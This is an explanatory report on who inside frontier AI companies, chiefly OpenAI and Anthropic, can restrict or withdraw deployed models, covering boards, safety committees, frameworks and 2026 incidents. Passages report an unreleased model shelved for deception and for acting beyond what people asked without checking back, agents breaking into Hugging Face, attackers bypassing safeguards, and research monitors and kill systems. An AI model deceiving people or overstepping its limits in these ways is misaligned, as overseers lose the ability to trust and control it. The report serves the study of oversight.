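# Who inside a frontier AI company can pause or withdraw a deployed model

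## What does taking a model offline involve, and what kinds of power can someone have over it?

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon. A deployed model is one that people or programs are already using. Taking it offline, or withdrawing it, means ending their access to it, either permanently or until further notice.

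These companies have written a good deal about how they decide whether to release a new model, but much less about who may take it out of service later. The people who control release often don't control withdrawal. One reason is that a model runs in many places.

### Where a deployed model runs

Customers reach a model by several routes, including the company's own app and its application programming interface (API), through which other firms' software sends requests to the model. Closing one route can leave the others open. OpenAI removed its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but kept offering them through the API, so businesses whose products used the models that way could carry on as before.

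Cloud companies also serve models they did not build. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page separates the platforms that Anthropic operates, including its own API and Microsoft Foundry, from those that partners operate, such as Amazon Bedrock. Partners set the retirement dates on the platforms they operate.

In an emergency, a developer may depend on another company to take its model offline. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and the company disabled both models for every customer. It could cut off access through its own app and API itself, and IsDown's copy of its status notice, *We’ve suspended access to Claude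 Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), lists both services as affected. For Bedrock, it asked Amazon to cut off access. About four hours after the order arrived, Amazon told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" in all regions, in a notice preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). If Amazon had chosen to wait, this would have become a contractual matter between the two companies, which no Anthropic executive could have settled alone.

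A company that hosts another developer's model can also decide on its own to take it offline. Microsoft, for example, reserves the right to retire a model with shortened notice if it finds a security or compliance problem.

Internal use is easier to overlook. A company's staff and automated systems may keep using a model after the public loses access, and may have started using it months before the public did. The June order expressly covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so ending public access alone would not have satisfied it. Company policies can be narrower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules on severe risks, covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

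Once a model's weights have been published and downloaded, nobody at the company can fully withdraw it. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own machines. The company can stop hosting the file and serving the model, but it cannot recall the copies. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how AI companies should respond to incidents, leaves such models out because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable".

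### From restriction to withdrawal

Where the company controls access, it has many options short of switching everything off. O'Brien and colleagues list limits on particular users, on how often people may call the model, on what it can do (such as filtering its outputs or stopping customers from retraining it), and on what they may use it for. The model stays in service under all of these limits. Rollback goes further and replaces the model or a recent update with an earlier version. This helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, so the same proposal also allows for pulling previous versions.

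Withdrawal is a further step, and it comes in degrees. The company can remove the model from the market, cut power to the machines that run it, or destroy the model and its data, which is the only option that is hard to reverse. It can also bar the model's return until an independent reviewer agrees.

The June 2026 case went through several of these steps in under three weeks. The government's order concerned foreign nationals, so a restriction should have been enough. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A company can restrict access this selectively only if it has already built the tools to do so. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new restriction, a safety classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests). The classifier blocked the bypass technique that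 had prompted the order in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

Ordinary retirement is also a form of withdrawal, but it is slow and commercial. Anthropic retires models mainly to free capacity for newer ones, and it gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. AWS's *Model lifecycle* page lists notice periods of six months or 45 days for Amazon Bedrock. Someone who can approve a retirement schedule may not have the authority to end access immediately.

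People also often use "pause" to mean delaying a release or halting training, neither of which affects live models. In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Nobody lost access, because the model was not available outside the company. Pausing training stops work on a future model while existing ones keep answering requests.

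### How authority works in a Delaware company

Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The bylaws or a board resolution set the duties of officers, including the chief executive. A chief executive who orders a model offline is therefore using delegated authority, and the board can ordinarily narrow that authority or reverse the order.

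The board can also delegate to a committee of directors, which may exercise nearly all the board's powers, but only to the extent that a resolution or the bylaws grant them. A committee called a "safety committee" might be able to order a withdrawal or might only receive reports, depending on what the resolution or bylaws say.

Courts generally leave business decisions to directors who act loyally and carefully, a principle that the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* presents as central to the state's company law. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested,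 and a person of sound judgment could approve it.

The Delaware Court of Chancery first applied this protection on 29 July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Shareholders sued over a financing that would raise two investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and the court dismissed the claims against the directors who had negotiated it. The case did not involve withdrawing a product, but the court's reasoning suggests that a PBC board could take a profitable model offline for the public's benefit with little legal risk.

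Public benefit corporation (PBC) status permits a board to put safety ahead of revenue but does not require it to. The statute would equally protect a board that left the model running. The public has no right under the statute to sue over how the board balances the two. Shareholders can sue, but only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less).

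### Six kinds of power

People say that a body "has power over" a model when they mean quite different things. Six kinds are worth keeping apart:

- To decide: an engineer on duty may switch the model off without asking anyone.
- To veto: a safety committee refuses a launch, and nobody else can lawfully override the refusal.
- To approve beforehand: a launch waits until the head of security has signed.
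- To advise: OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff leaders, recommends safeguards to management, which decides.
- To demand information: the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may ask the company for information that serves the trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain.
- To appoint or dismiss the person who decides: the same trust holds special shares that let it elect a majority of Anthropic's directors.

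A veto and a right of prior approval both let the holder block an action, but they have different effects when the holder cannot be reached. An action subject to a veto goes ahead, while one that needs approval waits. A right of approval may also be weaker than it looks, since the chief executive may be free to waive an internal sign-off rule.

Both powers apply to actions that someone else proposes. A live model keeps running without anyone proposing it, so a body that can only reject proposals has nothing to reject.

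### A model that helps attackers, found on a Saturday

Suppose a company has five directors and sells one model through its app, its API and a cloud partner. At ten on a Saturday morning, the engineer on duty discovers that attackers have bypassed the safeguards and are using the model to break into hospital networks. Their method is spreading online.

In the first hour, almost everything depends on the power to decide and how far down the company it extends. An automatic filter may already be blocking some requests. If the engineer has standing authority to restrict access, they can close the known attackers' accounts within minutes. But other people are sharing the attack method, so this won't contain it for long, and somebody must then choose between restricting the model more broadly and withdrawing it. If only the chief executive can order a withdrawal and they can't be reached, the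 model stays up. O'Brien and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance who has authority over these decisions, including who takes over when senior people are unavailable. They cite the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line trigger a stop.

The other powers are of little use in that hour. An adviser can call the chief executive's deputy and argue for withdrawal. Someone entitled to information can ask for the logs. A veto-holder can block the new feature planned for Monday, but that would not help any hospital. A right of prior approval may even do harm. If the company's rules require a signature for any major change to the service, including withdrawal, the engineer must find the signatory first.

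The board can act by Sunday. Delaware law lets directors meet by telephone, and unless the company's own rules require more, three of the five make a quorum and two of those three can carry a decision. Acting without a meeting is harder because all five must consent in writing or electronically, so one unreachable director can prevent it. The board can order the withdrawal itself or replace a chief executive who refuses. But it has to know about the attacks, and if it first learns of them from Monday's newspaper, it will have missed the chance to act over the weekend. A right to information therefore matters, as does a written recommendation from the advisers, which management can reject but will find awkward to explain away later.

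Suppose the company has withdrawn the model by Sunday night and engineers have a repaired version ready on Tuesday. If the company's rules treat putting the model back into service as a new release decision, the veto-holder and the approver can now keep it offline, even though neither had the power to switch it off on Saturday.

The power to appoint and dismiss takes most of the week to use, if not longer. Suppose a trust elects three of the directors, and those three have chosen to leave the model running. The trustees must learn what happened, agree among themselves, remove those directors and elect others. The new directors must then meet and instruct the chief executive, or find another. The power probably has a stronger effect earlier and unseen, when an executive deciding on the first Saturday whether to pause the model remembers who can remove whom. The strength of that effect depends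 on whether anyone believes the trustees would remove directors.

### Why authority over release may stop at release

Delaying a model's release loses the company revenue and perhaps its lead over a competitor. Withdrawing a model after release also affects customers who have built products on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could break those products and, in some industries, cause serious economic harm or deaths. Early withdrawals were easier because they happened before many users had come to rely on the models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. A safety team may be well placed to judge whether a model is dangerous but not know which customers, such as hospitals, depend on it. A company therefore has a good reason to involve other people in a withdrawal decision, but reaching them can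 delay it, especially on a weekend.

The company also has contracts in force with its customers. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, let the company suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes that there is a risk to its services, that the customer is breaking the rules on use, or that the law forbids the service. These terms plainly cover the attackers. It is less clear that a "risk to" the services includes a risk to hospitals, as it would have to for the company to cut off innocent customers too. Someone would have to consult lawyers, who may well find an answer.

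The biggest difference between approving a new model and withdrawing a live one is what happens if nobody acts. A new model stays out of service until someone approves it, while a live model stays in service until someone stops it. Doubt or absence therefore favours caution before launch and continued operation afterwards. OpenAI's framework follows this pattern. If a model's remaining risk is above the acceptable level, the company does not deploy it until it has added sufficient safeguards. Once the model is live, "response teams" investigate incidents and act to contain them "if necessary", but the framework's section on incidents does not identify who may order a withdrawal. A serious incident can prompt a fresh risk assessment. The only scheduled review is a six-monthly check on the company's most capable models, which requires a decision on whether to update the model's safety report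 but not on whether to keep the model in service.

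## Who decides at OpenAI before the board is involved?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to deploy a model, or names someone else to decide. Staff test the model and report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which makes a recommendation. The company's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out this process in a one-page appendix that deals almost entirely with models not yet deployed.

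The policy covers only harms that kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other procedures.

### From test results to a launch decision

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability under the framework: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development too.

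Before a launch, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as trials with human experts. If it has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well they work, and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. It aims to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. If it advised on a live model, that aim would favour restricting the model over withdrawing it.

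The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership makes "all final decisions", including whether to launch and how much remaining risk to accept. It can reject the SAG's advice, and it can decide without that advice because the framework expressly denies the SAG any ability to "filibuster". The SAG does decide a few things itself, such as whether the framework applies to a borderline model, which gives it some control over what the company examines.

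Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. OpenAI says this balances fresh perspectives with continuity, but members also depend on the person they advise to keep their seats. However, OpenAI records the SAG's reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except where the material is highly sensitive. Colleagues would therefore probably find out if the chief executive overruled the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also review the decision.

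The SAG was still part of this structure in autumn 2026. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment staff, they wrote a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they addressed the SAG as one of three bodies with "oversight responsibility for safety".

All of this depends on the staff who do the testing, and their place in the company can change without any change to the framework. The Financial Times and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of a reorganisation of the company's preparedness team in July 2026. On either account, formal decision-making power did not change, because the framework had never given that team any. A reorganisation could still affect the quality of the reports, which are almost the only information the SAG has.

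### When the danger appears after launch

A live model can return to the SAG for review if OpenAI changes it. The framework applies again if the company significantly changes how people can use the model, for example by letting customers retrain it, and the earlier reports no longer fit. It also applies if an update makes the model unexpectedly more capable. In these cases someone is proposing something new, so the review works much like a release decision.

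If a model has not changed but its safeguards turn out to be failing, however, OpenAI commits to checking the evidence and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. It does not commit to restricting or withdrawing the model in the meantime.

The framework's one emergency clause applies if a risk of severe harm "rapidly develops". The company can then ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the SAG's chair should coordinate with leadership "for immediate reaction as needed". The chair can speed up the advice and press for action, but leadership keeps the power to act. OpenAI's example is a change in its understanding of a model's safety, which could easily happen after release, so the clause could lead to a withdrawal. But it sets no deadline and has no procedure for when the chief executive cannot be reached.

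In the example of the Saturday attack on hospitals, the SAG's chair might be on the phone within minutes, but would still need to reach the chief executive or the designee. This takes almost no time if a designee is always on call with clear instructions, which the framework allows but does not require. The attack might not qualify for the fast track, because break-ins at a few hospitals could cause far fewer than thousands of deaths or serious injuries.

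OpenAI's security rules for High-capability models require on-call staff around the clock and procedures for returning systems to an earlier state, both of which would help in a withdrawal. They also call for several people to approve any change to critical infrastructure. This is a sensible protection against sabotage and mistakes, but it could delay a withdrawal if taking a model offline counts as such a change. A drill would reveal this kind of problem. In the 2025 version of the framework, however, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority and shifted its attention to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's own safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teaming is less likely than a drill to reveal that staff don't know whom to call.

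### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

The newer document's definition of systemic risk covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The hospital attack would be more likely to qualify under this definition.

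Its section 6 assigns responsibilities to companies within the OpenAI group. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the company's most capable models in the European Union and is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice, and its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. For more on who governs deployment, OpenAI refers readers back to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides.

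OpenAI's duties after deployment go further than those in the older document. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. For models under the EU's AI Act, it must reassess the risk and update its report on the model as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. Further training, riskier uses or a serious incident could do this.

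Writing those conditions down before launch is useful because the company will find it harder to explain away a warning sign it identified itself. But OpenAI's duty when one appears is to assess and report, which it could do while the model stayed in service. The ban on deploying a model with unacceptable remaining risk could be read as applying after launch too, so that OpenAI would have to withdraw a model that fails its reassessment. The wording fits a launch more naturally, and even on the broader reading somebody would still have to order the withdrawal.

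Neither framework names a person or job title with authority to withdraw a live model. OpenAI does specify who may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework: the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership.

The Preparedness Framework is most naturally read as letting the chief executive or the designee order a withdrawal, because it leaves them to decide whether to accept a model's risk, and keeping a dangerous model in service means accepting that risk. Other people may have the authority too, since OpenAI has an internal plan for safety incidents and its response teams may have instructions that the public frameworks leave out. Outsiders can't tell how far down the company the authority extends.

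### The training pause of August 2026

In August 2026 management had to apply the framework's strictest rule for the first time. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

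OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The largest planned run remained on hold while staff did smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and test the safeguards.

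OpenAI linked the slowdown to the evidence about Astra and to an earlier incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It said it needed time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, but told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident "specifically". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

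Management decided how far its own rule applied, and the pause was narrower than a literal reading of "halt further development". Some training and testing of Astra met the new security requirements, while "a significant number" of other workloads stayed paused. OpenAI could defend this on the grounds that the halt lasts only until it has specified the safeguards, which it was then doing. It could also argue that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, only that it might be. That defence is weaker, because in the Frontier Governance Framework the company describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

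The company announced the pause in its own name and did not say who had ordered it. The Preparedness Framework suggests that it was the chief executive or a designee.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against cyber misuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The largest training run was separate from this release. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* discussed resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

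The August pause did not withdraw a deployed model. OpenAI came closer to doing so immediately after the Hugging Face incident, when it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. This stopped finished or partly trained models, but only in research work. Staff then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

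### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped a launch planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

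These faults were especially serious in a model meant to work alone. OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to improve most at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

Deception is not one of the three capabilities that OpenAI tracks under the Preparedness Framework, but it matters for another requirement. A model with High or Critical capability also needs a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning the risk that the model itself acts against people's intentions. One way to show that the safeguards are sufficient is to show that the model has very few signs of deception. GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, so its successor would probably have needed such a report, and the test results would have made it hard to write a convincing one.

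Jain explained the decision publicly, but the framework does not give the head of safety systems the power to make it. Jain may have been the chief executive's designee, or may have been explaining the chief executive's decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described the decision as "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part and gave the company credit for it, but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

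This cancellation did not withdraw a deployed model either, so it is weak evidence of what management would do if one showed the same faults. It did not affect GPT-6 Astra, which had been in public use since 3 September. Cancelling a release also does not by itself end a model's use inside the company. Jain seemed aware of this, and told reporters that OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it".

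### Who can stop a model during research

OpenAI's rules and frameworks give staff clearer authority to stop models in research than models in public use. Under the rules it described in August, automated monitors check training and testing for signs of problems such as unauthorised access or data theft. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

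Half an hour of doubt is enough to stop the work without contacting the chief executive, unlike with a live model. Monitoring is compulsory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. For Astra, it covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

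OpenAI has also proposed a stricter default for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That would make continuing a training run more like launching a model. At the time, OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the idea into rules.

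By November the company had a faster way to carry out a stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a monitor sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. When that job next requests to run the model, the software checks its permission and blocks it. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software blocks all requests that depend on it until service returns.

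The 35 seconds start only after a person or program decides to stop the job. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern, and the teams then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A stop could therefore take about an hour even if everyone met their targets, with almost all of that time passing before Control Room was involved. The monitors can now shorten this by pausing a job directly when the risk is high enough.

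OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, places these controls within a three-stage process: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that during research, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). For internal deployment, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For external deployment, it focuses on protecting against misuse and misalignment at scale.

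Control Room covers only research. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its customer-facing service is more centralised and can already take deployments offline. So the company has the technical means to withdraw a live model quickly, but its two frameworks do not establish whether anyone below the chief executive or a designee may do so without asking first.

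## Can OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee order a live model withdrawn?

OpenAI's chief executive answers to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on safety. The committee is a group of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It can hold back the launch of a new model, and it can probably require changes to a model already in use. It is less certain whether the committee can order a live model withdrawn, because that depends on two documents OpenAI has not published, and the public ones support either view.

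### From advisory committee to independent committee

OpenAI's board set up the committee on 28 May 2024, soon after the company began training its next frontier model. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, who was also chief executive. The other five members were senior staff, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. Altman and the staff therefore held six of the nine seats on a committee meant to examine management's safety practices.

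The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing those practices and recommended, among other things, making safety oversight independent, and the board agreed. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, named Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June. Altman left the committee.

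The committee also gained the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. According to the announcement, it held this authority "along with the full board", which leaves it unclear whether the committee could act alone. Management would brief the committee on safety tests before major launches, and the committee would receive reports on post-release monitoring.

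The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI revised seven months later, is vaguer. It says only that the committee "provides oversight" of management's decisions on safeguards. Someone who read only the framework might conclude that the committee could review a launch but not stop it.

### What the attorneys general secured

Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, AI policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee, opposed the restructuring that OpenAI proposed in December 2024. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says the plan would have left the nonprofit with no more power over the business than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, reviewed the plan. OpenAI changed it, and in October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object.

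The restructuring left two organisations with the same mission: the Foundation and OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC) that owns the business. The Foundation held 26% of the PBC's shares at the time of the restructuring, but special voting rights let it appoint all of the PBC's directors and replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The SSC remained a committee of the Foundation.

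The most detailed public account of the committee's powers is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. It required the Foundation and the PBC to make a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security. "Effective" presumably means that the committee's refusal stops the action in practice, whatever legal form the right takes. The right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", so it preserves what the committee was already doing and does not clearly add to it.

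A separate clause lets the committee require steps that reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if the model is below the risk thresholds at which OpenAI would normally hold it back, so management can't defeat an objection by showing that the model passed every test in the Preparedness Framework. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power and calls the committee "a critical decision maker", a stronger description than the framework's "oversight".

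On safety and security issues, the agreements also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, whereas a PBC's directors normally balance several interests. A director who voted to keep a dangerous model online because withdrawing it would cost too much revenue would break this rule.

In practice, such a director would probably give a different reason for leaving the model in service. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology, and withdrawing a model interferes with its distribution. The director could argue, perhaps sincerely, that hospitals and schools using the model would lose more from a withdrawal than the public would gain. The rule excludes a bad reason for leaving a model in service, but it doesn't determine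 whether the model should be withdrawn.

Neither the California agreement nor OpenAI's public documents define "safety and security" in this context. Kolter has interpreted the phrase broadly, telling the Associated Press that the committee's concerns extended well beyond existential risks to cybersecurity and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). If the PBC accepts that interpretation, the committee can act on harms far smaller than the catastrophes the Preparedness Framework covers.

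### Does "halting the release" cover a model already in use?

"Release" most naturally means the moment a model goes into service. On this narrow reading, the committee can stop a release but has no power afterward. The rest of the clause supports this reading, because risk thresholds that "would otherwise permit release" are tests a model faces before launch. The history supports it too. In 2024 OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay a release, and Kolter told O'Brien that the 2025 agreements largely confirmed the powers it already had. His example was requesting "delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Inside Philanthropy, in a profile of the Foundation's directors, also described the committee as able to require fixes or delays before a model ships.

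There is also a good case for reading the clause broadly enough to let the committee order a withdrawal. The clause gives the committee power to require mitigation measures, with halting a release as only one example, and does not limit them to models that have not yet launched. The committee's general remit covers "model development and deployment", and deployment continues while people are using the model. People also usually "halt" something that is already under way. The committee also receives reports on models after release, which would be of limited use if it could only comment on them.

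The words "up to and including" are a problem for the broad reading because they appear to make halting a release the most drastic measure available, and withdrawing a live model is usually more drastic. A lawyer for the PBC could therefore accept that the committee may require new filters on a live model, or the removal of a dangerous function, but deny that it may require a withdrawal. A lawyer for the Foundation would answer that once a model has launched, halting its release means withdrawing it. Even *Not For Private Gain* (2026), which examined the agreements clause by clause, describes the power in one place as halting releases and in another as "stopping model deployment".

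The approval right also leaves the question open, because it applies to the PBC's actions, and keeping a model in service may not count as one. But if management reassesses a live model after a serious incident and formally decides to accept the remaining risk, that decision looks much more like an action relating to safety and security, and the committee could refuse to approve it. The committee's power over live models may therefore depend on whether the company's procedures require someone to make a decision that it can reject.

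The answer is probably in two unpublished documents: the written consent of 15 September 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority, and the contract that gives the committee its approval right. The California agreement quotes only part of the consent. It also required OpenAI to give the contract promptly to the Attorney General, so the Attorney General's office should know more about the committee's powers than the public does. The Foundation must also give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to those powers.

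The public wording lets the committee stop a launch and probably lets it require restrictions on a live model. The committee can also plausibly claim the power to order a withdrawal, but that claim is weak enough that an unwilling chief executive could ask for legal advice before complying. In the example of the Saturday attack on hospitals, getting that advice could take the rest of the weekend.

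Even with clear authority to order a withdrawal, the committee would face practical obstacles. It belongs to the Foundation, while the engineers who would switch off the model work for the PBC and answer to its chief executive. The committee would also need to find out about the attack. OpenAI has promised it regular reports and briefings before major launches, but no public document requires anyone to contact its members in an emergency.

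### Going through the PBC's board

If the committee lacks the power to order a withdrawal, its members can try to persuade the PBC's board to order one. The board can do so under its ordinary authority over management, however the word "release" is interpreted. The duty to consider only the mission applies to the board's decision too.

As of September 2026, nine people sat on both the Foundation's board and the PBC's. This overlap helps in an emergency, because directors who learn of a danger through the Foundation can meet as the PBC's board the same day and order a withdrawal. However, Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the committee that month, attend the PBC's board meetings only as observers. They have no duties to the PBC, and they can argue for a withdrawal but can't vote for one. If the nine are the whole of the PBC's board, the committee's other three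 members need two more directors to vote with them for a majority.

The Foundation's board could also replace the PBC's directors if they refused to act. But nine of the board's 11 members are also PBC directors, so they would be voting on whether to dismiss themselves or their colleagues.

### The two delays that Kolter described

For a long time the public did not know whether the committee had ever used its powers. When O'Brien asked in late 2025 whether it had halted or altered a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. He answered on 12 May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins.

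*Not For Private Gain* quotes the transcript of Kolter's testimony, in which he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times, the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and the wait for an answer had delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This is good evidence that the committee does more than receive reports. The informal delays may be the more important part. If a launch can't go ahead until the committee finishes its review, any member with an unanswered question can delay it without persuading anyone that the model is dangerous. That also gives the PBC a reason to prepare answers before the committee asks.

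The testimony gives little basis for judging how strong the power is. Kolter did not identify the two models or explain what was wrong with them, and it is unknown whether the delays lasted days or months. The word "requested" is weaker than the "require" in the California agreement. Management may treat the committee's requests as binding, or it may have agreed to these two because they caused little disruption. The lack of pushback fits either explanation. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen what happens when the committee insists on something that management strongly opposes.

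Both formal requests concerned delays, so they are not evidence that the committee has ever restricted or withdrawn a live model. They also predate the hardest decisions of 2026. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, credited the committee with the final say over new releases, including GPT-6 Astra. That is consistent with the committee's approval right, though the Preparedness Framework still assigns all final decisions to management. It is unknown whether the committee had any part in the September decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

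### Who sits on the committee

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026. If nobody else has left since 2024, the committee now has five members: Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Christiano.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on testing frontier models at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he remains an adviser to the government center but will stay out of all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

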